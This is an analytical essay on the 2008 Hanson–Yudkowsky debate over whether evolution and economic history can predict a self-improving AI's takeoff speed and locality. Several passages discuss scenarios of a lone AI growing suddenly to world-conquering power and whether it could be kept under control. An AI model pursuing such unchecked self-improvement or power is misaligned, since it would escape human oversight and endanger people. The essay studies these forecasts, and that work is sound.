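# Can evolution and human technological progress be extrapolated to self-improving AI?

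## The claim and the 2008 debate it comes from

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving the design of AI systems. To predict whether one will happen, and how fast, forecasters often look to the evolution of brains and the growth of technology and the world economy. In December 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this record can't be extrapolated to an AI that rewrites its own low-level algorithms, because that case "contains a feedback loop of an importantly different type". The economist Robin Hanson thought that the record can be extrapolated if it is described in the right terms.

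Yudkowsky made the remark in a comment thread under "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post he published on 1 December on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Hanson. A system improves itself recursively when it improves the processes that make it, or its successor, better at further improvement. Yudkowsky argued at length that this would break with everything before it. Hanson commented that you can describe any new thing as wholly unprecedented or as one more case of something familiar, depending on which features the description keeps. He added that growth through one channel had opened up further channels before, so the question was how similar those cases were to this one. Yudkowsky answered that his whole post only added detail to an old claim of his, and compared Hanson's approach to applying a gas law past the point where the gas becomes a black hole. He thought it a weak response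 to choose a description too coarse to mention the feedback loop and then extend trends from a time without one. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post and both comments.

Yudkowsky denied that we can infer from the curve along which brains or economies have improved so far that a self-improving AI will follow the same curve or its natural continuation. He did not deny that the past contains evidence, and his claim alone does not imply that AI will improve quickly. In the same post, he wrote that a system feeding its improvements back into itself might make almost no progress. His example was an optimizing compiler, a program that speeds up other programs, which gets faster the first time it is run on its own code but not after that.

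### Good's argument

The idea of the feedback loop is older than Yudkowsky's work. When Hanson seemed to credit him with it, Yudkowsky pointed to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often omit this condition, including Yudkowsky (2013), whose quotation of the passage in *Intelligence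 Explosion Microeconomics* ends just before it.

Good gave a reason to think the loop exists, but he did not say how much better each machine would be than its designer or how long each round would take. The outcome depends heavily on both. For example, if each round brought half the gain of the round before, the machines would keep improving forever, but their total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

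B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, it was "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. That factor of two, the one number Good offered, was a guess. Hanson had this sort of thing in mind when he complained in 2008 that earlier accounts of the idea were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail that growth economists work out.

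### Levels and returns

Good's factor of two is a guess about returns, meaning how much improvement a given amount of added effort or resources produces. The debate also relies on a distinction between the object level, which is what gets designed or improved, and the meta level, which is the process that designs or improves it.

Suppose a cook spends one evening a week improving a soup. The soup is the object level. The cook's palate, memory and habit of changing one ingredient at a time make up the meta level. Returns are how much one more evening improves the soup. They may hold steady, diminish once the salt is right and only small faults remain, or rise for a while if fixing one fault makes the next easier to taste. Each improvement also gives the cook a better recipe to start from next time, but it doesn't change the cook's palate. The palate is therefore a protected level, a part of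 the improving process that its own results leave unchanged.

Yudkowsky had argued in a June 2008 post, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", that for nearly all of history, optimizing processes have improved their products without much changing themselves. Natural selection produced cats, which did not redesign natural selection, and people produced science without rewiring their brains. He allowed a few exceptions, such as sexual recombination in biology and writing and science among humans, and thought that these slight changes to the meta level, the process doing the optimizing, were powerful enough to mark off whole epochs. He thought an AI that could rewrite itself down to the machine code would be different because its improvements would also make it better at improving itself. Hanson was wary of the distinction from the start. He wrote that Yudkowsky's story seemed to depend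 crucially on which innovations count as "object" and which as "meta", and that growth economists already had their own way of telling which changes raise growth rates.

### Fast and slow takeoff

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI to far beyond it in hours, weeks or months. A slow takeoff takes years or decades. Yudkowsky called a fast takeoff "FOOM", and in "Recursive Self-Improvement" he put it at weeks or hours. Ten days later he wrote that his argument would still hold if a FOOM took two years. He reasoned that a two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 sequential operations in a week, 10^17 in two years and 10^19 in a century, and he regarded that whole range as a narrow window. Two years is slow by the usual definition, so his thesis is somewhat wider than the label "fast takeoff" suggests. Hanson saw a practical difference, replying that if the AI became visible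 after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it.

The word "slow" is also misleading because it describes growth much faster than today's. Hanson thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition some time in the next century, lasting several years, to global growth two or three orders of magnitude faster than today's. Paul Christiano, who later took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual takeoff, proposed a test based on the order of events rather than on dates. Takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the current doubling time as about 25 years, so a four-year doubling would mean growth at about six times the present rate. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

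### How far apart the two men were

Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University who had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which he had founded and which later published the debate as a book. They argued on the blog from June to December 2008, according to the dates in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (Hanson 2011).

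On 18 November, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and would more likely than not arrive within a century. Programmers might write it directly, or might copy the workings of real human brains into computers, which Hanson called emulation. Some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite. The other two points concern the use of history. Mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy, and long-term trends are suggestive of future events, "but not strongly so".

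Hanson thought their largest disagreement was over how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance at under 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

Somebody might give an estimate below 1% for different reasons, because they expect AI to improve slowly, many projects to advance together, or brain emulation to arrive before hand-coded AI. Hanson leaned towards all three. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, which counts against his view on emulation. The term "hand-coded" is also outdated, since today's leading systems get most of their abilities from training. Good came closer in 1965, when he expected a large artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement,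 rather as a child does.

The historical trend alone cannot justify Hanson's estimate that a sudden lone superpower has less than a 1% chance of emerging. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the long series of growth rates failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of this at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson mainly doubted that one project would pull far ahead of all others, a question both men called locality. In "Wrapping Up", on 7 December, he named it as the real sticking point. He pictured a large community of developers sharing standards and content, so the AI sector might grow very quickly without any one member leaving the rest behind. Yudkowsky replied that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun each other than that AIs together will not outrun humans. An intelligence explosion could be fast but spread over a whole industry, or slow but confined to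 one firm, so speed and locality need separate treatment. When the two debated again in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, the motion was about locality. It asked whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs.

Hanson objected to both the "fast" and "local" parts of Yudkowsky's scenario, although Yudkowsky once wrote that most critics object to the first and Hanson to the second. On 10 December Hanson estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to world-conquering in about a week would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty doublings. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it mastered molecular nanotechnology, and more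 after that. What follows is about speed, since locality depends largely on other evidence, such as how fast know-how leaks between rivals.

### Two uses of history

Suppose the cook kept a diary and scored the soup each week. One way to predict later scores is to plot the past ones against their dates and extend the line. This works as long as she cooks one evening a week, but if she retires and cooks every night, the line will be wrong. The other way is to work out how many points the score rose per evening of cooking. Retiring wouldn't change that rate, though other things might, such as having already fixed all the easy faults.

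Yudkowsky rejected the first use and relied on the second. In June 2008 he wrote that forecasters who extend economic growth past the arrival of self-improving AI draw the wrong graph. The right one shows "optimization power in versus optimized product out, not optimized product versus time". Optimization power here means the effective search effort that any process applies. He thought the past was quite informative when graphed this way. Natural selection had acted on human ancestors with roughly constant strength, and he saw no sign that each step towards a better brain took far longer than the one before. He concluded that the returns to searching for better minds had not collapsed, at least up to the human level.

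So he did not contradict himself when he rejected one kind of inference from history and drew another, but he was still extrapolating. He extended a relation between effort and improvement from blind selection to deliberate engineering, and from minds below the human level to minds above it. He acknowledged this gap. One of the "small conceivable loopholes" he listed in his case was that insightful design might meet diminishing returns where evolution did not, and he said such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

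The main positions on the historical record divide along the same line. Two of them extend a curve over time:

- Hanson reads the past as a series of growth modes, each a long period of roughly steady doubling, and expects another, faster one.
- Others see a single curve on which growth keeps speeding up its own growth, and expect it to run away; Christiano has described AI as a further step along such a curve.

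The other two are about returns:

- Sceptics of any explosion hold that easy discoveries go first and later ones cost ever more, so that self-improvement will stall.
- Yudkowsky holds that nobody can extend the curve, but that the record still limits what the returns could be, and that those limits favour an explosion.

World output has grown roughly exponentially for decades, a fact that on its own fits more than one of these positions. Yudkowsky's 2013 report describes a view that he attributes to Hanson, while noting that Hanson had not confirmed it. In this view, a world full of clever agents who reinvest their gains simply grows this way, and a change from carbon to silicon gives no reason to expect otherwise. Yudkowsky instead interprets the growth as what such agents produce when they cannot spend their gains on larger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms.

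## What counts as improving the improver

Yudkowsky's account of economic growth depends on the premise that whatever did the improving stayed nearly the same while its products got better. If he was wrong, and organisms or people have often improved the thing that improves them, then a self-improving AI has precedents, and Hanson can use them to predict what it will do.

### The premise and the five levels

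In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, Yudkowsky compared natural selection and the human brain to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs but isn't rewritten by them. He thought the pace of progress had varied, because one adaptation or discovery often makes the next easier to reach. Products can therefore improve faster and faster while the process that makes them stays the same. He compared this to someone jumping from island to island, who reaches better and better islands without getting better at jumping, because good islands tend to lie near better ones.

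He also accepted that an AI would have something fixed beneath it, first the machine code of its processor and then the laws of physics. But the premise is only about fixed parts that do the optimizing, and neither of these designs anything. A brain does, and it works the same way whatever its owner learns. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start thinking by that rule.

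In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky divided that work into five levels:

- The metacognitive level is whatever builds the mind. For humans this is natural selection. For an AI it is the programmers and, after some point, the AI itself.
- The cognitive level is the mind's own algorithms, such as those of the visual cortex, which do a great deal of work that we cannot observe by introspection.
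- Metaknowledge is knowledge about how to discover things, such as science and mathematics.
- Knowledge is, for example, knowing how gravity works.
- The object level is a particular problem, such as building a bridge.

He called the boundaries "semi-arbitrary". A change at one level affects all the levels after it in the list, so he expected changes near the top to matter most.

Suppose somebody asks a capable AI to write a chess program. The AI uses what it knows to write the program, and is itself unchanged afterwards. Now suppose the request is for a better algorithm than X for storing, associating and retrieving memories. This is also a programming problem, but the AI itself uses X to remember things. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it and start the next problem with a better memory. Its work at the object level has become work at the metacognitive level. Human scientists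 who study memory add to what is known about it without changing how their own brains store memories.

Hal Finney, a professional programmer, asked in the comments what "better" would mean here. A new algorithm might store more but retrieve less well, or give better answers more slowly, and he expected that few standard algorithms could be improved much. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and which other tasks relied on it. He conceded that without such insight the AI would find it harder to rewrite itself, and human programmers would probably do most of the improving. The memory example shows how an AI's improvements to itself could help it make further improvements, but how much it gains depends on how well it understands its own parts.

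### Sex, cells and the choice of mates

Yudkowsky considered sex the clearest of the exceptions he allowed. Before sex, evolution worked by mutation, reproduction and selection. Sex added mating and the recombination of genes, so a product of evolution changed how evolution worked.

Yudkowsky found cells and DNA harder to classify. "Life's Story Continues" splits the speed of a search into three factors: how good the nearby options are, how many resources go into trying them, and how much search the process gets out of those resources. A cell boundary gives a set of genes a common fate and keeps the products of their chemistry together. This mostly improves the nearby options, and he thought it a matter of taste whether to call it a meta-level change. DNA separates information storage from the chemistry that uses it, which again opens up many new options, but it also copies more faithfully,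 so a genome can hold more information. He suggested that perhaps anything that changes the options so drastically should count as meta-level, then remarked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

This is a problem for the premise. The past is full of examples if every innovation that makes many later ones easier counts as improving the improver, but if only a change to the cycle itself counts, sex may be the only clear example in biology.

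Biologists call much of what lies in between "evolvability", a lineage's capacity to produce heritable variation that selection can use. This capacity changes as the lineage evolves. For example, the genes that copy and repair DNA affect the mutation rate, and they mutate too. Yudkowsky gave similar examples without using the word. Ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, could make a far wider range of proteins than cells were making when ribosomes first appeared, and this made many later adaptations easier to evolve. He also suggested that as brains got better at correcting errors, new mutations became more likely to be useful and less likely to kill.

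He expected such changes to be rare because natural selection has no foresight. A gene that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later still disappears unless it helps its carriers within a generation or two. A designer can make a change just because it will make later changes easier. Foresight separates an AI from natural selection, but human engineers have it too, so it can't by itself make AI different from everything before it.

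Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on the blog, thought the loop was millions of years old, because animals use their brains to choose mates and so influence which brains come next. Yudkowsky answered with the example of Jane Cavewoman, who falls in love with Johnny Caveman because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will make further mutations useful. Nobody chooses a mate this way. Mate choice puts more selection pressure on certain traits, but the mutations still arise without foresight. Tyler replied that choosing a mate draws on prediction, analogy and the rest of intelligence, and that females also create tests, such as long courtships, which expose a male's genetic quality. But he agreed that something new was coming, because intelligence had so far mostly selected among variants and would in future design them. This is close to Yudkowsky's view,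 though Tyler saw the change as one more stage in an old process.

### Farming, writing and science

Yudkowsky named writing and science as the human exceptions. He had not thought of farming until Hanson brought it up, and he took this as a sign of how differently an economist sees the past.

Yudkowsky then worked out how farming would fit. People realized that seeds grow into plants and told their children. This didn't improve anyone's thinking, and a poor diet may have made farmers think slightly worse than hunter-gatherers. But some areas now had a hundred times as many people, and taxes on surplus crops supported governments, cities and specialists. People in the cities invented writing. He doubted that a hundred times as many people had produced a hundred times as much new thought, especially before writing. He suspected that specialists mattered more, because one person who spends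 a lifetime on a subject may get further than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally.

So farming began as a piece of knowledge and ended by changing how people acquire knowledge. In terms of the five levels, humans have been improving their improver at the metaknowledge level for thousands of years, and Yudkowsky accepted that this had sped up progress. But they have not changed the cognitive level. His premise also requires that the cognitive level contribute so much to progress that changes to the other levels hardly compare.

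He had two arguments for this. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves nothing. And when AI researchers programmed large stores of facts into computers without anything like the brain's algorithms, the results showed no real intelligence. Both arguments show that science needs something like a human brain, but not that a better brain would speed up science more than better institutions would. Humans without writing or specialists had human brains and still did little science.

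### Hanson's test

In "Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism" (23 June 2008), Hanson derived a prediction about history from the premise. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by their effect on growth. New optimizing processes (natural selection, human culture and eventually a full AI) ranked highest. Improvements to the protected level of such a process, such as cells, sex, writing and science, ranked second, and object-level innovations ranked last. If this ranking is right, the largest speed-ups in the historical record should coincide with the first group and the next largest with the second.

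Hanson found that they do not. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record:

| Event | Billions of years ago |
|---|---|
| First cells | 3.8 |
| Bacteria-like cells that grow in threads | 3.5 |
| Single cells with a nucleus | 1.8 |
| Sexual reproduction in cells with a nucleus | 1.1 |
| Many-celled animals | 0.6 |

He wrote that perhaps two of the five belong in the second group and none in the first. He acknowledged that the fossil record is too poor for a close match. The human record is better, and in it the arrival of humans, farming and industry each raised growth by a similar amount, whereas the ranking implies that the arrival of humans should have raised it far more than the other two.

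Hanson also thought Yudkowsky was wrong about what caused farming and industry. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson thought it more likely that people slowly learned to manage plants and animals until they knew enough to stay in one place. As for industry, scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much result. He guessed that the key was networks of specialists, which an economy could support only once it was large and dense enough.

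Yudkowsky felt that Hanson had overinterpreted him. Five months later, his "Observing Optimization" argued that growth is a poor measure of how fast a process finds better designs. A new kind of wolf that uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better may replace the old kind, but if the supply of prey is fixed, there will be fewer wolves than before. To see the effect of sex, he would ask how quickly new adaptations replace old ones after conditions change, or how much genetic information a species can maintain against harmful mutations. He expected sex to have increased both, but either effect would be hard to detect in fossils.

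"Life's Story Continues" clarifies that an innovation's impact need not depend on how meta it is. Some object-level innovations have a huge impact. Multicellular animals, whose cells share the same genes but specialize, opened up a vast range of new designs without changing how evolution works. Meta-level changes are rare, so the record will mostly show one innovation opening the way to others.

The point about wolves is good, but Hanson had reason to be dissatisfied. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* Yudkowsky had written that after a change such as sex or science "everything proceeds faster from there". This sounds like a claim about something observable, but by November he had replaced it with a claim about quantities that neither man could determine from the historical record. Hanson commented that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his abstractions to history, he hoped there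 was other data to connect them to. Yudkowsky replied that he needed less data because he was only making rough predictions, more like predicting whether there are rabbit fossils in the Precambrian than predicting the doubling time of the next growth mode.

Hanson's test was also fairly weak. It used eight events, several with disputed causes, and Hanson himself decided which group each belonged to. That is too little evidence to refute the ranking, but it does show that the record doesn't obviously support it.

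His best point came at the end of the June exchange, when he asked why we should worry that a future meta-level change will cause a speed-up if such changes did not cause the past ones. Yudkowsky answered in November that the past shows what happens without recursion, so we should imagine what happens when somebody adds it. In his view, each earlier meta-level change fed back once or a few times and then stopped. Sex changed how evolution worked, but sexual species did not go on to redesign evolution repeatedly. An AI with a better memory algorithm, however, could use it while working on the next improvement, and so on.

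This does answer Hanson, because his test cannot count against Yudkowsky's prediction if history contains no sustained loop of this sort. But then the speed-ups after sex or writing cannot support the prediction either. By the end the two agreed on something weaker. Hanson accepted that meta innovations might on average be bigger than others, but insisted that other features, such as how many new options an innovation opens up, also help to predict its effect.

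### Tools that make tools

In November 2008 Hanson imagined a case closer to self-improving AI, a company called UberTool whose tools improve one another. Tool A helps make a better B, B a better C, and C a better A. The company plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He noted that such bursts of mutual improvement are common but usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

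The nearest real example Hanson knew was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of building better computer tools. His team built a working hypertext system and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and email to a thousand computer professionals. In the early 1970s the team lost most of its funding and dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made its members radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

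Yudkowsky replied in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive" that the tools had improved the wrong part of the process. If Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the effort of writing goes into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%, because a word processor can't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good arguments. In an earlier post, Yudkowsky had written that if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, there might have been "a situation on our hands". The laboratory also got most of its technology from outside. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own productivity adds only 0.5%. These figures are illustrative.

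Hanson doubted that the gains from computers were so small. He asked whether an office worker with modern tools was really only 10% more productive than one in 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into making still better tools count. Hanson also pointed out that many innovations let people change things they could not usefully change before, and asked why "recursive" should apply only to changes in mental architecture.

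On Hanson's view, an AI that could rewrite itself would still need thousands of small insights, and it would get most of them from a wider community. On Yudkowsky's view, the AI could supply those insights itself, because it would do the thinking as well as the mechanical work. Engelbart's failure fits both explanations and can't show which is right, since humans did all the thinking in his laboratory.

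The same dispute arose over computer chips. Tyler pointed out that chip engineers already use computers, so the progress of computers was already recursive. On 5 December Yudkowsky proposed a thought experiment to test this, in which Intel's engineers either had to work with computers from 1998 or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use them but not copy them. The industry then took about eighteen months to double the number of transistors on a chip. He guessed that this would become nineteen months with the 1998 computers and seventeen with the 2018 ones, but added that he had never worked at Intel and was ready to be corrected.

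The test is more useful than Yudkowsky's guess because it replaces the question of whether a process is "really" recursive with one that has a numerical answer, which is how much faster the next improvement comes if the product gets better. If he guessed right, chip design in 2008 was slightly recursive by this measure. One could apply the same test to Engelbart's word processor, or to AI systems that help build AI.

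### What a trained network would have to change

The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2008 could read, understand and rewrite its own source code. Today's systems are mostly neural networks. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines the network and trains it, and training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network can do. The program contains no separate algorithm for memory, so a network that read all its source code would not find out how it remembers the capital of France. "Rewriting its own low-level algorithms" could therefore now mean several things.

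A network might edit the code that runs it, or the software around it that stores its notes and passes its output to other tools. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-improving language-model systems by what they change: the prompt, the memory or store of skills, the weights, or the surrounding code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites the surrounding code. It still relies on outside benchmarks and human-written criteria to determine whether a change has helped. If only the surrounding code changes, the network, which does most of the thinking, remains a protected level in Yudkowsky's sense.

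A network might instead change its weights, which would reach the cognitive level. In 2008, a commenter named Drucker objected that if a mind is a tangle of connected systems, replacing parts of it will be like performing brain surgery on yourself, and there will be far more dead AIs than live ones. Yudkowsky replied that programmers write plenty of software with replaceable parts, and that an AI that understood its own algorithms would not test changes at random. He conceded that a poorly written AI might be such a tangle and would then probably stay inert.

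Trained networks look more like Drucker's tangled system than Yudkowsky's tidy program. Training still improves them by repeatedly adjusting all the weights slightly in whatever direction reduces the network's errors, and nobody has to know what any particular weight does. So Drucker was wrong if he thought a tangled system could improve only through targeted changes to specific parts, and Yudkowsky asked for more insight than improvement requires.

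The remaining possibility is that the AI designs a successor. It might find a better network layout, training method or data, and then train a new network from scratch. This is work at the metacognitive level, and the AI can do it without changing its own code or weights. Good's argument was already about machines that design better machines. One commenter on "Recursive Self-Improvement" suggested describing self-improvement as an AI building the next AI with itself as a template, and thought it was irrelevant to the argument whether the AI modified itself in place.

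The commenter was right that the loop does not require self-editing. If an AI finds a better way to store memories and trains a successor that uses it, the successor starts the next round with a better memory, just as the AI in Yudkowsky's example did. The argument depends on each round producing a system, whether the same AI or a new one, that is better at carrying out the next round.

The generation time, the time one round of the loop takes, does change. An AI that edits its own running code might finish a round in minutes. One that trains a large successor has to wait for the training to finish, and needs a lot of computing power for the training and the experiments before it. Yudkowsky's forecast of a takeoff in weeks or hours therefore depends much more on self-editing than his claim that the loop is new does.

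Zhang and colleagues set a stricter condition. They argue that fully autonomous self-improvement probably requires introspection, meaning that a system can simulate its own operations and obtain an adequate description of the part it is going to change. They start from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that reproduce. He thought that a machine below a certain complexity can only build machines simpler than itself, while a machine above it can build others at least as complex as itself, provided it contains a description of itself. Zhang and colleagues think the evidence shows only "quasi-introspection" in current language models.

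This condition makes sense for a network that edits itself, but it is less of an obstacle for one that designs a successor, because the description it needs is the recipe for training a network, which engineers already keep in ordinary files. The authors also use a scale from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. At the first level, a system changes its code without necessarily getting better. At the second, it gets better at its tasks within a fixed method. At the third, it gets better at improving, and they judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached this level. They review systems that modify themselves, so this does not settle how far a laboratory has come if its models do part of the research on their successors.

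### Kind or degree

A commenter, Ian C., asked Yudkowsky whether a human editing the genes that control brain development would be the same class of recursion with a longer cycle. By the five levels it seems to be, since people would be using their brains to redesign the process that builds brains. Yudkowsky didn't dispute this, but answered that the returns would be slow because we understand so little about how genes affect brains, brains are a messy starting point, and each round takes eighteen years. He thought a generation with an average IQ of 140 would still have an almost inconceivable effect on society, though he would not call it an intelligence explosion. Another commenter objected that even a 5% gain per generation would compound. Yudkowsky agreed that this would probably be humanity's future if computers and other technologies were not going to get there first.

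So the loop he had in mind does not have to contain an AI. The human version is less dramatic because it is slower and the people in it understand less of what they are changing, but both are differences of degree. In June, Yudkowsky had also described a milder case, in which new drugs each added five points to people's IQ. He thought this would affect the protected level slightly, and he could believe that the economy would then double about every seven years.

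AI therefore differs from past cases in degree, but along several dimensions at once: how much of the improving process a loop changes, how many times it feeds back, and how long each round takes, which can be minutes or millions of years. Sex changed the process of evolution itself, but it did not lead to a series of further redesigns. Writing changed how people think together but left their brains as they were. Computers have repeatedly helped design new computers, though perhaps only weakly. Gene editing could change the brain repeatedly, but only once every eighteen years. An AI that designed better AIs with little human help would go further than any of these on nearly every dimension, and that combination has no precedent.

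Yudkowsky was right that the complete loop would be new. But an AI could also do a tenth or half of the work of designing its successor, so there is no sharp line between the complete loop and what came before. Hanson's precedents are relevant to these partial loops. They are a much weaker guide to a loop in which AI does nearly all of the work, because in every precedent human brains or natural selection still did most of the improving at their usual speed.

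## When a past trend supports a forecast about something new

Hanson and Yudkowsky spent much of their 2008 debate disagreeing about when a pattern in past events justifies a forecast about a new kind of event. How much we can learn about self-improving AI from evolution and human technological progress depends partly on the answer.

### Inside and outside views

At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Hanson proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. In "The Weak Inside View", published on 18 November, Yudkowsky recalled that this surprised him, because it had never occurred to him that his theory ought to produce numbers. He thought it could predict that something would speed up, but not that a doubling time would fall by half.

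He defended this by sorting problems into three kinds, using a distinction from psychology. You take the inside view when you predict an outcome by working through the details of the case, and the outside view when you predict it from how similar cases turned out.

- The strong inside view works when every part of a problem is precisely predictable. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone launched it.
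- The outside view works better when a problem resembles many earlier ones and people tend to be too optimistic. Somebody planning a new kitchen should ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took, and shouldn't adjust for all the reasons why theirs will go more smoothly.
- The weak inside view is for new things, where the underlying causes have changed. Here Yudkowsky thought the best we can do is picture the causes and draw loose, qualitative conclusions, and only where the support is lopsided.

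Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in the last group. He was suspicious of extending any trend past a change in what produced it, and his main example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In 2008 he would not have bet against anyone who extended it to 2015. But the futurist Ray Kurzweil extended his graphs well past the point where a thousand dollars buys a billion times the computing power of a human brain. Yudkowsky objected that all the data came from human engineers whose neurons ran at a constant speed. If better-designed minds that think a million times faster took over, progress ought to speed up. He did not say by how much, and he allowed that computing power might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and then stop.

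This argument is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size. Suppose half the time between chip generations goes into thinking, and the other half into building factories and waiting for tests. Engineers who thought a million times faster would then only halve the total, at least until they found quicker ways to build and test. Yudkowsky avoided this problem by predicting a speed-up without a number. But a takeoff in weeks or hours is a claim about size, which the weak inside view can't support by its own rules, so he needed a separate argument about how much an AI's improvements would help it make further ones.

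### Hammers and hemlock

Hanson replied the next day, in "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that it was unhelpful to divide arguments into deep causal ones and superficial analogies. He argued that every argument uses an abstraction, which keeps some details and ignores others, and that a good abstraction keeps the right details for its purpose. To work out how hard a hammer hits, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy it loses in recoil. You need its volume and mass to decide whether to carry it in a tool kit, and its texture and colours to decide whether it would look good on the wall. A hammer and a mask might have similar colours, which matters for decorating a room but not for carrying them. To predict growth, Hanson trusted the abstractions of growth economics, in which the arrival of machine minds resembles the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

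Yudkowsky thought this skipped the hard part, finding out which details matter. In "Whence Your Abstractions?" he gave the example of a thin ten-foot pin. It has little volume or mass, but anyone who pictures putting it in a tool kit will see that shape matters too. He also pointed out that Hanson drew a conclusion about AI by grouping it with farming and industry, but never drew one about hammers by grouping them with other things.

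To show the difference, Yudkowsky gave two ways of predicting that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to reason that Socrates is human and other humans who drank hemlock died. The other is to reason that hemlock contains coniine, which disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has the body chemistry for it to work. The chemical argument would hold even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. You could also use it to recognize that the prediction might fail if Socrates had unusual receptors that coniine did not fit.

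But people knew that hemlock kills long before they knew anything about coniine. The Athenians who condemned Socrates correctly predicted from past cases that it would kill him. The chemical argument is better only because chemists have studied a vast number of organic molecules and know how they behave. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the parts of a self-improving AI in 2008, and nobody has it for today's trained networks.

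Hanson answered that his grouping was not arbitrary. As he understood it, Yudkowsky's scenario involved a mostly autonomous system whose capacity depends mainly on what it knows, and which suddenly grows faster because a feedback channel expands. Economists study such systems, and he wrote that thousands of researchers had vetted their abstractions over decades. In "Test Near, Apply Far", on 3 December, he argued more generally that because theories are easy to invent, we should test them where we know a lot before we rely on them where we know little. For example, if somebody explains the vast voids in the distant universe by a new kind of matter, we should ask where we could find or make some nearby.

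Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have used this rule to predict the arrival of human intelligence. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict it well. So the rule can fail in the kind of case they were arguing about. Untested theories wouldn't necessarily have done better, since an observer who allowed them would have had many to choose from, most of them wrong.

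Yudkowsky raised a stronger objection in "Underconstrained Abstractions", that several theories can pass the same test. His example came from endogenous growth theory, the branch of economics that tries to explain where productivity growth comes from. In one model, people form new ideas by combining old ones, perhaps three at a time. A hundred old ideas then allow 161,700 combinations, so there are always more ideas than anyone can explore, and progress depends on how many people are exploring them. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model's predictions use only this last step. Any theory in which ideas outnumber the people exploring them would fit the data equally well, so a good fit is no evidence that people form ideas by combining three old ones.

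He thought Moore's law had the same problem. The number of transistors might depend on the passage of time, on how much money firms invest, or on how much thinking engineers do. All three increased together, so the record fits each explanation. But the explanations lead to different forecasts if engineers suddenly think a million times faster. If only time matters, the pace of progress stays the same. If money matters, the effect depends on whether investment rises too, and if thinking matters, progress speeds up.

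Even a correct trend may not support the forecast drawn from it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used Moore's law to estimate the computing power of machines in 2008, and by Yudkowsky's account he was roughly right or a little low. Moravec also calculated that this would be enough to match a human brain, and expected human-level AI at about that time. That forecast was wrong because he couldn't infer from the hardware trend how much hardware an AI would need or when anyone would know how to program it.

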